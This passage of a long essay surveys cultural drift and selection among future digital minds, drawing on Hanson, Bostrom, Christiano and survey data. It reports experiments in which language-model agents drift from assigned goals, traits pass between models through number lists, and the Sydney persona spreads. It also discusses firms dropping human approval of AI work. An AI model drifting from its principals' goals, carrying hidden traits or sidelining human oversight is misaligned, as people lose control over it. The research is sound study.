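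If the fall in fertility that Hanson blames on drift continues, he expects several centuries of shrinking population and little innovation. Groups like the Amish and the Mennonites, who he says double every twenty years, would then inherit most of the world. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a critic's post, asks whose problem this is. It argues that cultural evolution is working normally if more fertile cultures replace a less fertile one, and that all the losses Hanson lists, such as liberal values and technical progress, are losses only to people who already care about them. Hanson replied that this was indeed his point. He said that people who liked the culture of the Roman Empire should have wanted to prevent its replacement, and that looking at one's own culture from outside helps one see the threat. That is a fair answer, but it makes his argument a warning to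 the members of one culture, whereas he had called the problem one for all of humanity.

Another commenter doubted that the Amish would stay Amish, since liberal branches could split off and grow, as liberal societies have emerged from strict ones before. In that case, the values of the groups expected to win out would drift too.

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson sees no reason to expect digital minds' natural rate of drift to differ much from ours, if they inherit our mixture of caution about change and admiration for people who bring it about. He also thinks that strict human control could make drift worse, because digital minds could not form their own cultures and everyone would go on sharing one. He is more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, where he suggests that people seem more willing to let markets rule AI systems than to let markets rule people. Competition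 among AIs might then be harsh enough to end the drift, though only by letting selection determine which values survive.

### What forty years of surveys show

The best measurements of human values suggest that countries are growing apart rather than converging on a single world culture. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981. They converted answers to 40 questions from 406,185 respondents to a scale from 0 to 1, covering the 76 countries that had taken part more than once, and measured how far apart the national averages were in each round. The averages moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions.

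The spread between countries grew most on questions about tolerance and obedience. Between the first round and the last, it rose by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. When first surveyed, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. The latest figures are 18 per cent in Australia and 49 per cent in Pakistan.

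Hanson could reply that he was talking about elites, whereas the survey covers whole populations. He could also point out that neighbouring countries have become more alike, even as regions have moved apart. Jackson and Medvedev find that the link between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled in strength over the period. Both trends would make sense if the world were sorting itself into a modest number of regional blocs, leaving far fewer cultures than the peasant world had but far more than one.

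The movement looks more directed than random. On the questions that diverged most, Europe, the Americas and Oceania moved steadily towards individual freedom, while averages in Asia and Africa stayed about level. Richer countries also had more distinctive values, mainly in the West. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, to about $50,000. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Divergence across the whole sample has slowed, which is consistent with some kind of pull on values, but a group of random walks also spreads more slowly over time.

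Surveys record people's answers but not their reasons, so they can't show how much of this change was drift and how much was reflection. We can also learn little from them about change over millennia. Australian acceptance of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74 between the first and latest surveys, and another rise of that size would exceed the top of the scale. Over thousands of years, the important changes would probably be on questions that nobody in 1981 thought to ask.

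### Goal drift in AI agents

Experiments on AI systems are shorter still, but researchers can set the starting goal and see how it changes. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models run a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned, in a market where no share served both goals. They then sent it news stories and emails from unhappy stakeholders that favoured the other goal, but never told it to switch.

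The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80 per cent to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. A forceful reminder that this was the agent's only goal reduced drift for every model. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments that the models read and write).

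Arike and colleagues also looked for early signs of intrinsification. They had agents temporarily pursue one goal as a means to another, then checked whether the agents returned to the original goal. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. This seems to be partly due to pattern-matching, which became stronger as the record of past actions grew. An agent whose record is full of one kind of purchase tends to keep making that kind.

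Newer models resist the direct pressure but can still pick up drift from other models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with models from 2025 and clearer instructions. All except the older GPT-4o-mini held to the profit goal for 30 rounds. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly carried on drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder version, where the earlier agent had first pursued a temporary goal for 32 rounds, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal.

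Many of the others seemed to know the goal, since they put new money into the right shares, but they failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. People who take over an old institution often do much the same, because it is easier to start something good than to close something bad. This result matters more for the long run than how an agent behaves on a fresh task, because nearly every task in an old society starts from someone else's work. The effect depends on the setting. Menon and colleagues got different results, which they regard as preliminary, in a simulated emergency room where agents had to rank patients in a queue.

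An experiment that runs an agent for 100,000 tokens covers about 75,000 words, or eight hours of steady talk. A thousand years contain 365,000 days. Suppose a day's experiment found that an agent's values had moved by a thousandth of the scale, which would be very hard to detect. If that was one step of a random walk, the values would typically move 60 per cent of the scale in 1,000 years. If it came from a steady push, they would reach the end of the scale in under three years. If something pulled them back, they might never get much further than they did on the first day. The experiment could not distinguish these cases. It can show that values can drift in a particular way, and whether clearer instructions or better training would reduce that drift. Finding out how the changes add up would take repeated measurements over long chains of successors.

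### Traits and conventions that pass between models

Developers often train new models on text written by older ones, which could pass on traits that nobody meant to include. Cloud and colleagues showed an example of this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a model to love cats, had it write lists of numbers, and then trained a second model on the lists alone. The second model also became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

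Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect in more cases than the original study did, but also found that it was fragile. They worked mainly with the open model Qwen2.5-7B, training each student on 10,000 lists stripped of everything except three-digit numbers, commas and spaces. Most such experiments use LoRA, which saves computing power by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model.

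The effect also depended on the model's instructions. In one test, every training example began with a line telling the student that it was ChatGPT. When the test prompt included the same line, the student mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of its answers, compared with 1 per cent when the line said it was Qwen. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable channel, which seems right for open models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but outsiders cannot check whether the same explanation holds there, because OpenAI does not publish how its training service works. The instability is not entirely reassuring, because a successor could pass every test under one set of instructions and still have the inherited trait under another.

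A group of models can also develop values that none of them has individually. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two agents picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five turns and knew nothing about the group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by the fifteenth round, and groups of 200 took about as long.

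The reward for matching made agreement spread fast, so 200 agents did not need far longer than 24 to agree, as they would have under neutral drift. The process also favoured some letters over others, whereas under neutral drift each letter would win in proportion to its starting share. In one two-letter game with Llama 3.1, agents with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. By the third turn the figure was 56.3 per cent, because of how the agents reacted to different histories of success and failure. Testing one agent at a time would have missed this small, persistent bias.

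Once a group had agreed on a letter, it kept using that letter until the researchers added agents that always played the other one. The share of such agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter was already in place. In laboratory experiments with people, the figure was about 25 per cent. One Llama 3.1 group switched without any added agents because its bias towards the other letter was so strong. In a society of digital minds, imitation could produce long periods without change, interrupted by sudden switches. But agents have no reason to care which letter they use, and a moral rule that burdens its followers might spread quite differently.

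### When people and their advisers move together

Suppose developers build superintelligent systems that pursue whatever people want. So far, people's genes have been much the same everywhere and their cultures have mostly changed slowly, which gives such systems something fairly steady to follow. After superintelligence, people could change their own desires through gene editing or direct changes to the brain, and they would ask the same systems which changes to make. What people want and what the systems do would then depend on each other. This feedback can settle down, go round in circles or become as unpredictable as the weather. At each step, most people might approve of the next change, such as making children less cruel or less prone to boredom. After several hundred steps, people might want things that nobody at the start would have accepted, however long they thought about it.

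A small extension of the random walk shows how this could happen. People and AI systems are placed on the same scale. Every year, each takes its own random step and also moves a tenth of the way towards the other's previous position. After 1,000 years, the gap between them is typically about 2.4 steps, but both have moved about 22 steps from the start. Anyone who checked in any year would find the systems well aligned with people. If human biology also pulls people 1 per cent of the way back to the start each year, the pair typically stays within about seven steps of it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people alter the part of their biology that pulls them back.

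One reply is that a superintelligence would foresee the drift. If people at the start do not want their civilisation to become alien to them, a system that serves them would look for a way to prevent it. As a last resort, it could cure some diseases, stop anyone from building a successor and switch itself off. But this only works if the system gives priority to the people who built it. A system that serves whoever is alive at the time has no reason to prefer its founders' wishes, and a system that does prefer them partly locks in the founders' values. Another reply is that new facts should not change what a rational mind ultimately wants. Even if that is right, a mind can also change without being given a reason, through habit, imitation or an edit to its brain.

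Feedback might also keep opinions fixed instead of making them drift. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people who are trying to estimate a quantity with one AI adviser. The adviser learns from everyone's opinion, and everyone learns from the adviser. Each person treats the adviser as an independent source, although its view already includes their own. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the adviser then learns from the resulting opinions. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never reaches the truth if the number of people, multiplied by the adviser's trust in each person and by each person's trust in the adviser, is greater than 1. For 100 people, this happens if each side gives the other's stated confidence more than a tenth of its full weight.

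Above that threshold, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence comes in at a steady rate, so early accidents count for more and more and later evidence hardly matters. In the random-walk model, by contrast, people and their advisers keep taking full-sized steps for ever. Whether the values of a society with AI advisers would keep drifting or become fixed may thus depend on whether its members grow more certain over time. The proof assumes that people never notice the echo, and it concerns a question with a right answer. If a question of values has no right answer, a group could still become certain of whatever it happened to believe early on.

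Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 agents, with opinions taken from an online debating forum, that consulted a shared authority which summarised the group's views back to them. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale. Since the agents and the authority all ran on the same small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, some of the agreement may have come from that model's biases, like the preference for certain letters in the naming game.

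The researchers also studied real people, using a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. At each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one, variety began to rise more slowly or fall faster, as it would if models trained on recent human text were narrowing what people talk about. When the researchers followed individual heavy users and allowed for other influences, all six measures pointed the same way, but only two were statistically significant.

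Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, and it is weaker than it may look, because the topics people raise with a chatbot are an indirect guide to what they value. They suggest randomised trials, run either by chatbot companies or by outsiders using a browser extension to alter what a chatbot tells some users. To test the whole feedback loop between users and chatbot, a trial would have to keep two groups of users apart over several versions of the chatbot, retraining one group's chatbot on its own conversations and leaving the other group's unchanged.

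## How competition would select among posthuman minds and institutions

Selection, unlike drift, can change a civilisation's values even if every mind keeps its opinions for life. An employer could stop drift by restarting every worker each morning from a stored copy, and still change the workforce's values by choosing which workers to copy.

### What selection needs

Selection requires variation, inheritance and unequal growth. The members of a population must differ, their successors must resemble them, and some types must grow faster than others. Suppose type A grows at a rate *a* and type B at a rate *b*, and call the ratio of A to B the odds. Then after a time *t*,

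ln(odds) = ln(starting odds) + (*a* − *b*)*t*.

The logarithm of the odds therefore changes at a steady rate equal to the difference between the two growth rates. A type that starts as one in a thousand of the population reaches half once its odds have doubled ten times. One that starts as one in a trillion needs forty doublings, so being a billion times rarer adds only thirty.

If one type grows at rate *a* and the rest of the population grows at rate *b*, the type's share of the population, *p*, changes at the rate (*a* − *b*)*p*(1 − *p*). The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures variation in the population. It is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everyone is the same type, however much the two growth rates differ.

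Imperfect inheritance can cancel an advantage. Suppose a rare sect has 10 per cent more children than its neighbours in each generation. Its share of the population will still shrink if more than about 9 per cent of those children leave and nobody joins.

### Growing into new room, or replacing what is there

Suppose that one mind in a thousand reinvests everything it earns, while the rest spend some of their earnings on holidays and art and so grow 10 per cent more slowly. When the reinvesting type has doubled ten times, the others have doubled nine times, so the ratio of reinvesting minds to others has doubled once. At that rate, the reinvesting type needs about 100 doublings to reach half the population.

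There may not be room for that many doublings. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much, so our power use could double only about 44 times before it matched the Sun's output. By the time the whole economy had grown that far, the reinvesting type would have doubled about 49 times and would still hold only about 3 per cent of it. These figures follow from assumed growth rates and depend heavily on the gap between them.

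| How much more slowly the rivals grow | Doublings the type needs to reach half | Its share when the economy uses the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,000 | 0.14 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 100 | 3 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 40 | 92 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 20 | Over 99.9 per cent |

A civilisation could therefore reach the limits of its solar system with its values mostly intact if it spends a little on things other than growth, but probably not if it spends half of what it could invest. Growth beyond the solar system would be slower. Bostrom notes that even settlers moving at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate proportional only to the square of the elapsed time, while a population that copies itself freely grows exponentially.

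Selection can work much faster when the amount of hardware is fixed. Suppose an employer has 1,000 computers, each running a different emulated lawyer, and one lawyer does 10 per cent more work than the others. The employer can overwrite the other 999 with copies of her in an afternoon, without waiting for her to grow rich and buy more computers. Even if he is cautious and only doubles the ratio of her copies to the other lawyers at each daily review, her copies will fill half the computers in ten days. A 10 per cent difference in output becomes a 100 per cent difference in daily growth because the employer acts on the lawyers' ranking, however small the gap between them.

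New resources may thus run out before competition for them changes much, while decisions about copying could remake a workforce within weeks. But copying determines who does the work, and ownership of the results depends on investment. A lawyer with a billion copies may own nothing, and if the owners keep control, their values could matter more than hers.

### Wages and lineages in Hanson's economy

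Hanson's emulation economy is the most detailed account of selection by copying. Suppose that running an emulated lawyer costs $10 a day and that clients pay $100 for her day's work. Anyone who runs another copy makes $90 a day, so people keep making copies until the supply of lawyers has pushed her pay down to little more than $10. A shortage of human lawyers can last for years because new ones have to grow up and go to law school. Hanson expects most emulations to earn barely enough to exist while working for at least half their waking hours. Most would live in beautiful virtual worlds, free of hunger, cold and illness, but they would have to keep earning their computer time.

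Employers would copy the best workers, so Hanson expects most emulations to descend from about a thousand humans. He compares their ability and drive with those of Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. He also expects them to be more religious and more often married than people today, and less neurotic, less interested in sex and less afraid of death. He attributes these differences partly to the choice of which people to copy and partly to poverty, because he thinks low wages would bring back the strict values of farming societies that wealth had weakened.

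Copying a few people billions of times could shift values that employers weren't selecting for. If they copied only the thousand most suitable people out of eight billion, they would be choosing one in eight million. If suitability for the work follows a bell curve, those people would average more than five standard deviations above the mean. If a trait such as a lack of interest in having children had a correlation of only 0.1 with suitability, its average would rise by about half a standard deviation, so the typical emulation would have it more strongly than about 70 per cent of people do now. The shift would be smaller if only a few million people agreed to a scan, and a weak correlation across the whole population may not hold at the extremes.

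Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime", a brief period in which people can behave in ways that do not help them leave descendants. His main evidence is the low birth rate in rich countries, which he also blames on cultural drift. Bostrom agrees that humans are out of evolutionary equilibrium, and observes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks. In *The Future of Humanity*, he notes that average incomes rose because the world economy had been growing at about 3 per cent a year and the population at little more than 1 per cent. If conditions stayed the same for long enough, he expects that people would evolve a desire for big families or an aversion to contraception, and population would eventually catch up.

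Hanson expects the dreamtime to end unless some power controls almost all reproduction everywhere. Partial limits would favour whoever was best at evading them. This argument is about the eventual outcome and gives little indication of how long it would take to reach.

### Whether everyone ends up at subsistence

The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always outgrow the food supply and return the poor to bare subsistence. In the interview with Patel, Shulman says that nature is generally in this state, with organisms multiplying until hunger, fighting or disease stops them. He does not think today's low birth rates show a way to avoid it, because one mind that wants to copy itself, or one firm that profits from copying it, is enough to start the expansion.

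But he denies that a whole civilisation must end up poor. If each individual owns a share of the natural resources and nobody can take anyone else's, those who want many descendants divide their own shares among them, while the others can stay rich. Crowding then affects only some families or jurisdictions.

A basic income could leave everyone unable to cover their running costs if minds can copy themselves freely. Suppose a fund pays out $1 billion a day, split equally among a million minds that each cost $1 a day to run, so each receives $1,000 a day at first. If every mind copies itself once a day, there are more than a billion after ten days, and the payment no longer covers anyone's costs. Shulman suggests a law requiring parents to give each new mind a minimum endowment. This would stop the collapse, but it would also forbid creating some minds whose lives would be much better than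 ours, because their parents could not afford the endowment.

Property rights offer an escape from competition only if nobody ever overturns them. Bostrom expects theft, whether by force or by capturing governments, to move wealth on balance towards those who care only about growth, because they would be more productive and so better at stealing. He also points out that property rights don't cover resources that nobody owns yet. Secure property rights seem able to preserve pockets of comfort, perhaps large ones, but not the owners' present share of all resources.

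### Patience and saving

Owners also compete with each other, even when they all obey the law. Blume and Easley (2006) proved in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* that in an economy with complete markets, whether a consumer survives in the long run depends entirely on her patience and her beliefs. In a complete market, people can insure against, or bet on, every possible event. A consumer fails to survive if her share of total consumption shrinks towards zero.

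In the simplest case, where everyone has the same beliefs and a standard (logarithmic) taste for consumption, the selection rule favours patient people. Economists measure impatience by a discount rate, and someone with a rate of 2 per cent a year values a pleasure next year 2 per cent less than the same pleasure now. Each year, the log-odds between two people's shares of consumption shift towards the more patient person by the difference between their discount rates. If patient savers discount at 1 per cent and everyone else at 2 per cent, savers who start with 0.1 per cent of consumption have half of it after about 690 years. Among minds running at 1,000 times human speed, the same shift would take about eight calendar months if they discount by the subjective year.

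Running out of room would end the competition to expand, but ownership could keep shifting from the impatient to the patient even after the economy had stopped growing. The impatient borrow from the patient to spend more now, then repay them out of everything they earn later.

Beliefs affect who gains wealth because people bet on them. A sect that bet its savings every year on the world ending would lose them to its neighbours. Blume and Easley show that, other things equal, markets favour people who revise their beliefs correctly when they see new evidence and who did not rule out the truth at the start.

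They also show that these results can fail when markets are incomplete. For example, if the law forbids people to pledge their future wages, the impatient will always have those wages to live on. Such a law seems to be a fairly mild way for a society to slow this kind of selection. Patience is also compatible with many aims. A mind that wants to write music in a million years' time can save as much as one that wants only to own more. Whether good aims bring some other disadvantage is a separate dispute.

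### Bostrom's two bad endings

In 2004, Bostrom considered how competition would affect the minds themselves and described two ways it could go badly wrong while technology continued to advance.

In one scenario, emulations gradually outsource their own thinking. An emulation first buys arithmetic from a specialist program, then hires a language program to express her thoughts, and later an executive program to read her goals and manage her life. Programs that follow a common standard are easier to combine, so they sell better. An emulation who prefers to do her own thinking loses out over time to competitors who buy theirs. Eventually all the work might fall to networks of specialist programs, none of which is conscious. Bostrom objects to this outcome because a rich and brilliant society would have nobody in it to benefit, not because machines would have replaced biological humans.

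He considers the possibility that a human-sized mind is the most efficient unit. A mathematics program might work well only with a language program built to fit it, and both might have to fit the same executive program. But the human design was at best the right one for nerve cells, and he sees no reason to be confident that it would still be the best once engineers could link parts of different minds at high speed. Nobody knows which parts of a mind make it conscious, so it is unclear whether outsourcing mental functions in this way would remove those parts, or whether doing without them would save money.

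In the other scenario, minds remain conscious but have no time for anything they enjoy. Play, friendship, art and curiosity helped our ancestors survive, but in future the fittest minds might do nothing except repetitive work that makes tiny improvements to some measure of output.

People have always danced and told jokes, although neither provides food. One explanation is that such displays are hard to fake and so advertise health, intelligence or loyalty, as a peacock's tail does. Future minds might need such displays too, but Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and minds that copy themselves don't need mates. An auditor could inspect a mind directly instead of relying on its displays. And some displays have no value in themselves, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth.

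Hanson's emulations fall well short of this, since they have some leisure and mostly love their jobs. Competition would preserve rest only for as long as rested minds did better work, however much the workers themselves valued it.

People who keep their hobbies need not die out. Bostrom distinguishes losing all one's resources from becoming a shrinking part of a growing whole, but he regards even the latter as a disaster because of everything the others' resources could have been used for. He adds that the damage could come early, because a state that expected its rivals to overtake it might give up resource-intensive pleasures in advance. His remedy is a singleton that changes which behaviours are rewarded, but this raises other problems.

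### Whether competition would produce variety and cooperation

Competition has not made all living things alike. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025) gives the example of plankton, which compete fiercely in water that is much the same for miles, yet no single species has replaced the rest. One reason is that as a species spreads, others gain by specialising against it, which shrinks its advantage.

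In the selection rule, the difference in growth rates then depends on the type's share. Suppose a lineage of lawyers wins 10 per cent more business than its rivals while it is rare, but loses one percentage point of that advantage for every three points of market share it gains, because its opponents learn its habits. At a 30 per cent share the advantage is gone and the lineage stops spreading. When a type's advantage disappears in this way before it has taken over, selection ends in a mixture of types.

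Millidge also argues that competition produced the values people now fear losing. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not, so affection, fairness and anger at cheats were all useful. He thinks a society of many AI systems might develop similar values for similar reasons. Hanson says that competition has governed life for four billion years, and that most creatures with brains seem to have had lives worth living.

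Millidge lists the conditions this requires. No agent can be strong enough to ignore the others. Agents must gain from trade, remember who cheated, and communicate well. They must also find it too hard to calculate each time whether cheating would benefit them, because otherwise they would not need a general rule against it. He concedes that AI systems might not meet several of these conditions. They might be able to read each other's minds, merge instead of trading, or work out the best moment to betray a partner.

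Cooperation seems the more likely part of his prediction, since ruthless minds would still gain from keeping their bargains with each other. It is less clear that they would care about anyone outside those bargains, given that humans cooperate very well in running factory farms despite the harm to the animals.

### Firms, cultures and states

Competition also selects among institutions, and this could matter well before anyone can run an emulation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. Firms have to please customers, who have money because firms need workers. In the United States, wages have made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending.

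If AI systems can do the work better, a firm that insists on human approval falls behind one that doesn't. For AI staff running at 1,000 times human speed, an hour's wait for a manager's signature would feel like about six weeks. The slower firm's owners may have good reasons for requiring approval, but its customers can still leave. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) opens with the economist Armen Alchian's remark that the survivors are those who make profits, whatever their reasoning or motives.

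Kulveit and colleagues see a similar pressure on governments. A state needs its citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and police, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to listen to them less. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI firms and had automated police might listen less still, and any state that refused to automate would fear the states that had automated.

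Harmful ideas have also needed people to carry them, so a movement that ruined its followers usually disappeared with them. That limit weakens once AI systems write, read and pass on ideas, since ideas can then spread simply because machines reproduce them easily. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example, the moody and hostile personality called Sydney that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in early 2023. Users posted the conversations, later models trained on text that included them, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar personality in unrelated models such as Llama 3.1.

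Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to correct another can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI firms and supports everyone who has lost a job, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Firms with money for lobbying can also change the laws meant to restrain them. People's loss might be only relative, leaving them rich but with little influence, or absolute, leaving them unable to outbid machines for land and energy. These correspond closely to Bostrom's two senses of being outcompeted.

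*Gradual Disempowerment* offers reasons and historical parallels but does not estimate how fast any of this would happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection is fair for the later stages, in which machines do nearly everything, but the early pressure on firms to automate requires only that AI systems do some jobs more cheaply. The claim that competition will displace those who resist is also incomplete, because competition removes a firm only if its rivals are free to do what it refuses to do. A rule that binds every firm in a market takes away the penalty for restraint within that market. States have no comparable authority above them, so the claim seems stronger for states than for firms.

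### Copies too exact to evolve

All of this assumes that the population keeps producing different types with different growth rates. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that advanced technology would meet that condition. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, answers the claim that limited resources and competitors who can pass on their traits are enough to guarantee selection. He asks how much selection there would be, and uses an equation due to George Price:

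change in the average of a trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness.

The covariance is large only if the trait and fitness both vary a good deal and are correlated. With two types, the equation gives the *p*(1 − *p*) rule above. If all copies are identical, the covariance is zero.

Yudkowsky imagines tiny machines that copy themselves every 1,000 seconds, and a faulty one that takes 0.00001 seconds less. The faulty type would need about 100 million doublings to double its numbers relative to the normal type, but a single machine's descendants would use up the atoms in the visible universe in fewer than 300. Engineers could also encrypt the machines' instructions so that changing one digit scrambles everything and the resulting machine doesn't work at all.

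He thinks companies hardly evolve either, because they inherit so little. Much of a firm's character comes from its senior people, who cannot be copied into a new subsidiary. If a firm's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, selection can accumulate improvements over only about that many generations. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per 100 million letters. People design a firm's complicated features, and bankruptcy does little more than show whether the design worked.

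He argues against the claim that evolution would keep building complex new adaptations, and he seems right about that. But Hanson's and Bostrom's scenarios require much less evolution than that. A commenter on the post describes a population of machines that stop copying themselves when a switch is triggered, and one machine whose switch is broken. Its descendants could take over in a single round of selection, without evolving anything new. Similarly, choosing one lawyer out of a thousand takes only ten doublings of the odds.

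Bostrom accepts that engineers could almost eliminate copying errors. But minds would still change as they matured, bought improvements, met new ideas or combined parts of other minds, and some of those changes would favour growth. A society might have to ban experiment and stagnate to prevent them all. Perfect copying would also preserve the desire to multiply if a few people in the founding population already wanted that above all, as Bostrom thinks a few in ours do.

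The objection holds when the minds start out alike in the traits that matter, when they either stop learning or are regularly reset to a stored copy, and when nobody can release a new design without a thorough check. A billion copies of one lawyer, restarted every morning by a single company, would hardly evolve. The objection fails when many developers compete, because they will design new types for whatever sells, and deliberate design produces variation faster than random mutation does.

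Exact copying may make selection among firms stronger than it is today. An emulated chief executive can be copied, and Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together. A successful firm could open a thousand branches whose managers have the same memories and the same view of the firm's purpose. If a rival with different managers did the same, customers would be choosing between two kinds of company that each passed on their character almost perfectly to new branches.

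## Whether good values are a handicap in competition

Selection can only work against good values if holding them slows people down. Carlsmith denies that human values have to lose just because biological humans will be slow and expensive workers compared with digital minds. He does think that once technology is advanced enough, there will be almost no job that a biological human does most efficiently.

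He separates labour from the values that direct it, and both from the things people value. When parents hire a guard to watch over their sleeping children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. The guard has to be good at fighting, but the parents don't. In the same way, a woman who could not earn anything in an economy of fast minds might own AI systems that trade, build and defend her property, and she might spend the proceeds on her grandchildren. Her values could then control as much of the world as anyone else's.

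Getting an AI system to pursue its owner's aims may take extra work, which AI researchers call an alignment tax. For example, a developer may find it easier to train a system to make money than to look after children well, because profit is easy to measure. Carlsmith sets this tax aside and asks whether good values would still be a handicap if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. An owner who forbids her systems to lie would still lose contracts that can only be won by lying. Better training methods would not prevent this loss, because it comes from her values.

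### Races that everyone would rather stop

Suppose two states are claiming 100 unowned oilfields. Either state can claim fields faster, but only by burning 40 per cent of the oil in each field it claims.

| What the states do | Fields claimed | Usable oil, in full fields |
|---|---|---|
| Neither hurries | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Both hurry | 50 and 50 | 30 and 30 |
| Only one hurries | 90 and 10 | 54 and 10 |

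Each state gets more oil by hurrying, whatever the other does. So both hurry and end up with 30 fields' worth of oil when they could have had 50. Carlsmith calls this a negative-sum dynamic, meaning competition that leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative, as arms races often do.

Good values are at no special disadvantage in a wasteful race for a resource such as oil. A state that wants the oil for hospitals loses as much as one that wants it for palaces, and both would gain from a treaty that slowed them down. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to check. He thinks writers on ruinous competition too often confuse these races with a harder problem, in which people with good values lose ground to a rival who does not want to stop.

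### Copying a rival's strategy

The hopeful view of that harder problem takes its name from a proof about games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who owns it. Suppose the second player had a method that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then use the same method as if they were the second player. Both would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method.

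In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) applies the idea to competition with AI systems. He assumes that if an AI with bad aims can use a strategy to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size can use a similar strategy and gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to do with it, as with money. If the assumption holds and people with good values start with 90 per cent of the world's resources, they can expect to keep about 90 per cent.

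The usual imaginary rival is a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would put off making them while it built factories, found allies and secured its territory. Someone who wanted a universe full of happy people could do the same, then use the resources differently.

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good*, had already argued that natural selection does not favour selfishness as such. If a rival were filling the universe with copies of himself, an altruist would gather resources too, or join with others to stop him, rather than spend everything on making people happy. Christiano thinks selection favours patience, as it does among savers in an economy with complete markets. Over a thousand years, influence passes to those who cared at the start about what would happen in a thousand years. Most selfish wants concern the near future,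 so he expects the values that last to be mostly altruistic.

He gives two reasons why history looks less encouraging. Animals can't plan far ahead, so evolution gave them direct urges to breed and to take what they need. Until now, nobody has been able to pass on values reliably. For example, as a charitable foundation grows, its aims drift back towards those of the people it can hire. Both obstacles would disappear if planners could give their successors exactly the values they chose.

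His optimism still allows for large losses. He guesses that, by his own standards, a mixture of humanity's long-term interests would be only "modestly" worse than his own values, meaning perhaps by a factor of ten. But he also thinks altruists could create most of the value in the world with only 1 per cent of its resources, because few other people would set out to create large numbers of happy lives.

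Shulman made a similar argument in 2012 about two civilisations spreading through space, one that wanted rich and happy lives and one that wanted only to spread. The first could send out almost equally fast probes with an added instruction to create happy lives once there was nowhere left to go. Any probe would have to carry a huge store of software and star charts, so Shulman estimated that the instruction might slow it by only one part in a trillion. At close to the speed of light, that would delay it by about four days over a journey of 10 billion light years. Distant galaxies are also receding too fast for anyone to reach, which limits how much a small difference in speed can add up.

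Hanson replied that the strategy would work but would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

### Who has to be patient

A civilisation that cares about the distant future can copy a patient rival's strategy, but people today mostly care about the nearer future. The writer Wei Dai raised this problem in the comments on Christiano's 2019 post. Suppose people own 90 per cent of the world's wealth and devote a tenth of it to the long run, while AI systems with other aims own 10 per cent and devote all of it. People then have 9/19, or about 47 per cent, of long-run influence. Christiano regarded the AI systems' gain as a one-time advantage that would not keep growing. Dai replied that a one-time loss of influence could still destroy much of the future's potential value.

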